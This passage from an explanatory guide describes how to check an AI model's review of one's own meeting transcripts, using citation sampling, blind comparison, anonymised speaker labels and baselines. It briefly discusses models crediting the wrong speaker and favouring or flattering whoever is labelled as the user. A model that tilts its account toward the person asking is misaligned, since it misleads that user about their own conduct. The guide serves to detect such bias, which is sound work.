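The script should also check who said the words. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, had three AI tools pick out themes from a two-hour focus group, then checked all 168 passages the tools cited. They found 21 errors. Fourteen were passages spoken by the researchers leading the discussion, who were clearly labelled in the transcript and whom the tools had been told to exclude. Five more passages matched only partly, and two didn't support the theme. A text search would probably have passed all 14 of the researchers'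 passages, because the words do appear in the transcript.

The next step is to read a few lines either side of the quotation. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) is the closest study to this kind of checking. A model rated the communication styles of 20 employees of one organisation from 90 days of their meeting transcripts and workplace messages. The employees then compared the model's ratings with their own, and could read the excerpts and reasoning behind each of the model's ratings.

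In 411 such comparisons, they agreed with the model 141 times, rejected its rating 142 times, switched to its rating 31 times, and chose a rating in between 42 times. They gave no clear verdict in the rest. Some rejections may reflect a wish to look better, but others were based on facts. One person who had hosted meetings found other people's comments credited to the host. Another explained that a "Don't do it" was banter between close colleagues. A third pointed out that a single worried remark shouldn't put every rating for worry at the maximum.

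If you chair the meetings, it's worth checking whether some of the interruptions the review found were just you moving the agenda along. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compares how people and models label pieces of online discussion as positive, negative, both or neither. In the 36 cases where they disagreed most, people usually chose "neither", while the models tended to find something positive. Some of these passages were greetings or a moderator managing turns ("All right. We get it").

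### How many citations to read

If you don't want to read all 120 passages, you can number them and have a script choose 30 at random. A random sample is better than the first 30 because the model may have put its best examples first.

Say that six of the 30 don't support the claim. In some of them Ana had finished her sentence, and in others she was agreeing with you. Six in 30 is 20%, but a different 30 would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% range runs from roughly 8% to 39%. If the true rate were below 8%, a sample this bad or worse would turn up less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 39%, a sample this good or better would be equally rare. Somewhere between about 10 and 46 of the 120 citations are therefore likely to be unsupported. (Strictly, the range is a little narrower, because you have already read a quarter of the list.)

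A review can contain many bad citations even if you find none in a sample. If 10% of the citations were bad, the chance of drawing 30 good ones in a row would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Finding no errors in 30 therefore makes an error rate much above 10% unlikely, but a review with 120 citations could still have around 12 bad ones. Drobinin read at most ten citations after each batch. Finding no errors in ten is consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%, although Drobinin's samples added up over many batches. If a review cites only a dozen passages, it is better to check them all than to sample.

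Even a high error rate in the sample doesn't by itself disprove the finding. If a fifth of the citations were wrong, you would still have about 96 real interruptions.

Checking a sample of citations also can't reveal what the review left out. Hill and Dahil's team also gave their three tools ten set topics and compared the results with those of an expert panel. On average, the tools marked only about 30% of the passages the panel had marked. Two human analysts marked 34%, so the task was hard for them too.

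The tools still agreed with the panel on 93.5% of all the labels, but a tool that marked nothing would have scored about 92%, because the panel had applied each topic to only 7.8% of the passages on average. Overall agreement will be high for any rare behaviour, so when you compare your own labels with a model's, it is more useful to check how many of your interruptions it found and how many of its interruptions you accept.

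### Count the times you waited

To find what the review missed, you can go through ten of the 40 meetings, chosen at random, from start to finish before you look at what the review listed for them. As you go, you can mark every time a colleague challenges you, whatever you did next. If the transcripts have reliable start and end times, a script can find each turn of yours that began before the previous speaker finished, and you can decide whether it was an interruption. If the transcript allows only one speaker at a time, you will need the recording to find these overlaps.

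*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a similar precaution. Before relying on a model, the researchers compared its notes with a person's on two of five discussion groups. The two sets of notes largely overlapped.

In the example, your ten meetings give these figures.

| | A colleague challenged you | A colleague said something else |
|---|---|---|
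| You interrupted | 30 | 60 |
| You let them finish | 90 | 540 |
| Share interrupted | 25% | 10% |

The finding holds, but in a weaker form. You interrupt 25% of challenges and 10% of other remarks, so you do interrupt more when challenged, but you still hear out most challenges. If you had interrupted other remarks at the same rate, "when challenged" would have been wrong even if every citation was genuine.

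A review's total can be correct even when the list behind it is wrong. Suppose the review also listed 30 interruptions for these ten meetings, but only 24 were real and it missed six others. The total would still be right because the six false entries offset the six missed ones.

The reverse can happen too. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), a model found mentions of ethics review in 21 interviews and human coders found them in 22. But the model counted 43 or 44 mentions and the coders counted 33, even though the model had 23 interviews to read and the coders had 30. They may have differed on where one mention ends and the next begins. Likewise, if you interrupt, Ana carries on, and you interrupt again, it helps to decide in advance whether that counts as one interruption or two.

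You can also use the transcripts to run the same count for your colleagues. If they all interrupt a quarter of the challenges they receive, you have learned how your team argues, and "defensive" describes them as well as it describes you. A participant in Shang and colleagues' study objected to a high dominance score for this reason: "Swap in any teammate in these meetings and they'd also look dominant."

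Shang and colleagues suggest that future tools could look for counterevidence automatically, but they didn't test the idea. The case for this check rests on logic, since you can't tell whether challenges make a difference without looking at what happens when there are none. The check doesn't show why they make a difference. Your colleagues might save their objections for the last five minutes, when you are in a hurry, and the hurry could explain the difference.

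### Split the archive in two

A model that looks through 40 meetings for whatever stands out will usually find something. If it considers 20 unrelated habits, and each has a 5% chance of looking striking by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

One safeguard is to split the meetings into two files, odd-numbered and even-numbered, so that both cover the same months. The same request can then be made about each file in a separate new chat. If the finding appears in only one review, it may be due to chance. A stricter check is to take a finding from the first file and count how often the behaviour occurs in the second. The finding came from the first file alone, so it can't have been picked for being striking in the second.

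This is different from running the review twice. Krzemińska and colleagues liken their repeated runs to a method from psychology that compares people's scores on two halves of a questionnaire. But their runs all used the same recordings, so they tested only consistency. Averaging the runs improved it. For one group of measures, about when a conversation needs a change of approach, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average reliability rose from 0.57 for a single run to 0.83 for the mean of four. An average can still be consistent but wrong, as the interview scores in Zhu and colleagues' study were.

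Reviewing two halves of an archive separately also tests whether you repeat a behavior, because the halves contain different meetings. No published study appears to have tried this on a personal archive. Any swapped speaker labels would still affect both halves, and both come from the same job. If the model tells nearly everyone that they interrupt when challenged, its reviews of the two halves will agree whether or not you do.

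### Mix in a stranger's review

You can test how much of the review would fit anyone by asking somebody with a similar job at another company to make the same request about their own meetings and send you only the findings. You then take ten statements from each review and remove names, projects and anything else that reveals the source. A third person shuffles the statements and keeps a record of which review each came from, and you rate how well each of the 20 describes you, from 1 to 5. If your own statements average 4.1 and the other person's average 3.9, most of what felt accurate was general.

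Without the stranger's statements, a high rating is hard to interpret. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people rated 77.2% of a model's inferences from their own chat histories as accurate. That could reflect real insight, but *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that participants generally found made-up predictions about their behaviour convincing when they thought an AI had produced them. They rated these predictions 0.66 points more valid, on a seven-point scale, than predictions supposedly based on astrology.

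It helps to choose statements that are about equally critical. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people judged favourable made-up predictions to be more valid and more personal than unfavourable ones. If the stranger's review is kinder than yours, you may prefer it for that reason.

You can also arrange the statements in ten pairs, with one from each review, and pick the statement about you in each pair. Guessing would get five right on average, eight or more about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time, so nine correct choices would be good evidence that the review describes you in particular.

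*Science versus the stars* (2008) reports a test of this kind, in which 52 students tried to tell a true summary of themselves from a bogus one. They did better than chance when the summaries came from a personality questionnaire, but not when they came from astrological charts. Their accuracy ratings showed the Barnum effect for both kinds of summary, so the ratings alone could have hidden this difference. However, the students had filled in the questionnaire themselves and may have partly recognised their own answers.

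A good score shows that the review matches your picture of yourself. You are likely to give a low rating to a true statement about something you have never noticed in yourself, or to attribute it to the stranger. This check is therefore best for judging the review as a whole, and a low rating is not enough reason to reject a single finding that the transcripts support.

### Ask people who were there

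If the review says you interrupted Ana on 3 May, you can ask her whether she had finished her sentence, or play her the recording of that moment. This is better than asking "Do I interrupt people?", because she may say no to be polite. To check the wider pattern, you can give several colleagues a list of six habits that includes interrupting, and ask which two you show more than other people do. It's best to ask before you mention the review, because afterwards they will have its finding in mind.

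People who were present can supply what the recording lacks. One of Shang and colleagues' participants said that their team usually chatted informally for five minutes before anyone pressed record, so the model had only the formal part to work from. But those participants were checking descriptions of themselves, and there seems to be no study of colleagues checking a model's review. Colleagues have their own interests, too. Someone who reports to you may understate how often you interrupt, and someone you overruled last week may exaggerate it. Anonymous answers help with the first problem but not much with the second.

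### Hide which speaker is you

This finding can still flatter you even though it is a criticism. "When challenged" can work as an excuse, because it makes your interruptions sound like a reaction to other people. A harsher and possibly more accurate version might be that you talk over Ana.

You can check for favouritism by having a script replace every name, including names people say aloud, with a neutral label such as Person D, and remove clues such as "as your manager". In a new chat with memory switched off, you can then ask how each person handles disagreement, without saying that you are Person D, and compare the model's account of Person D with the original review.

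The check has to happen in a new chat, because a fresh copy of the model that receives only a censored version of the case can't react to the missing details. Christian and Mazor tested the alternatives on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared a model's answers with those it gave when it didn't have the person's race and gender. Including those details moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average, on a logarithmic scale of odds. Telling it to answer as if it didn't know them increased the gap to 9.24, and putting a censored version of the case into the same conversation still left a gap of 7.25.

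A script is also safer than asking the model to remove the clues. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own censored versions, it never mentioned race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction.

A quicker method is to ask as an outsider, for example by saying that you are advising the team. The evidence for this is thin, and the model's answer still isn't necessarily neutral. In Yuan and colleagues' small study, the models replaced the narrator's interpretation with a different but equally confident one in six of 36 third-person cases and three of 36 first-person cases. Those numbers are too small to establish a difference, but they show that a model can contradict the narrator without better evidence.

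You can also swap the labels. In both chats you tell the model that you are Person D, but in the second you exchange D and B throughout the transcripts, so that Ana's words appear to be yours. The model should criticise the same remarks in both chats, whichever label they carry. If it describes D as "seeking clarity under pressure" in the first chat but accuses B of talking over people for the same remarks in the second, it is favouring whoever is labelled as you. It helps to run each version three times, because a single difference could be chance. Christian and Mazor used much the same design with disputes, but nobody appears to have tried it on meeting transcripts.

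A final check is to ask, in another new chat, for evidence that Person D lets colleagues finish when they disagree. The model will almost certainly make a case, so that alone proves little, but you can compare the case with the first one. In the example, the second case could cite the 90 challenges that you heard out, which were in the transcripts all along. If both cases are persuasive, the question determined the answer, and the counts are a better guide. This check is based only on reasoning.

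None of these methods will reveal a mistake unrelated to who is asking. If the transcription program mixed up you and Ana, for example, the error will remain under the neutral labels.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Another company's model may well make the same mistakes when it reviews the transcripts, so it may not provide an independent second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

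Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily help either, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions but was often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a similar overlap in forecasting. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

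As with the neuroticism scores, one likely cause is shared training text. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) warns that models with similar training can agree too readily when they discuss how to label a passage, and so reinforce a bias. With meetings, another, simpler cause is that both models receive the same faulty transcript.

Suppose two models each label passages as interruptions or not, and each is wrong about 20% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 4% of the passages, so their agreement would be strong evidence that a label was right. If they made exactly the same errors, both would be wrong about the full 20%, and their agreement would add nothing to one model's label. The studies suggest that models fall somewhere in between, but those studies used exam questions and forecasts, which are unlike an argument about a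 timeline.

Asking the second model to grade the first one's review has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A second model is more useful when it disagrees with the first, because the disagreement shows which passages are worth reading. Both models may still be wrong about the passages on which they agree.

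### Test the advice on one behaviour

You need new conversations to test the advice to pause before replying. It helps to choose one behaviour and define it in writing before you start. For example, you might count an interruption when a colleague is disagreeing with you, you start speaking before they finish their sentence, and they stop. Saying "right" or "mm" wouldn't count, nor would an overlap caused by a bad connection.

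You also need a baseline from before the change. In the ten meetings you marked by hand, there were 30 interruptions in 120 challenges, or 25%. You can mark the next ten meetings by the same rule and compare percentages rather than totals, since a quiet month will bring fewer challenges. It's best to keep the same transcription service, and the same model if one does any of the labelling, because an update to either could change the count. Ideally, someone would remove the dates and mix the old transcripts with the new, so that whoever marks them doesn't know which came after the change.

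With ten meetings, you can detect only a large change. Suppose there are again 120 challenges. If each interruption were independent of the others, the count would have to fall from 30 to about 16 before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 40 meetings before and 40 after, a fall from 120 to about 90 would be enough. In practice, interruptions tend to cluster in a few heated meetings, so you would need bigger falls than these.

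The timing of the baseline matters too. In the earlier example, you usually interrupted people ten times a week but asked for a review after a week with fifteen interruptions, so the count was likely to fall whether or not you read the advice.

This is regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The fall is smaller if bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, but it doesn't disappear. With a correlation of 0.2 between one week and the next, you would expect a fifth of the excess of 5 to remain. The expected count is then 11, which is still a fall of 27% without any effort on your part. After an unusually good week, the count tends to rise, so good advice can seem to have made you worse.

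The ten meetings you marked by hand avoid most of this problem, because they came at random from the whole archive.

You might also interrupt less because the project ended or because a colleague who provoked most of the arguments left. You can allow for this by counting something you aren't trying to change, such as how often Ana interrupts other people in the same meetings. If her figure falls as much as yours, the meetings have probably become calmer. You could also toss a coin each Monday to decide whether to keep a note saying "pause" on your screen that week, then compare the weeks with and without it. The programming course described earlier similarly randomised its reminder emails, but between instructors. Pausing may become a habit that lasts into the weeks without a note, which would make the note look less useful than it was.

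These steps come from ordinary experimental design. No published study appears to have followed people who used them after a model reviewed their conversations.

Fewer interruptions may also not improve the meetings. The teachers in Utah asked more focusing questions, but this had no detectable effect on how much pupils explained. Before you start, it helps to choose a measure of the result you want, such as how many of Ana's objections get an answer, and count that too.
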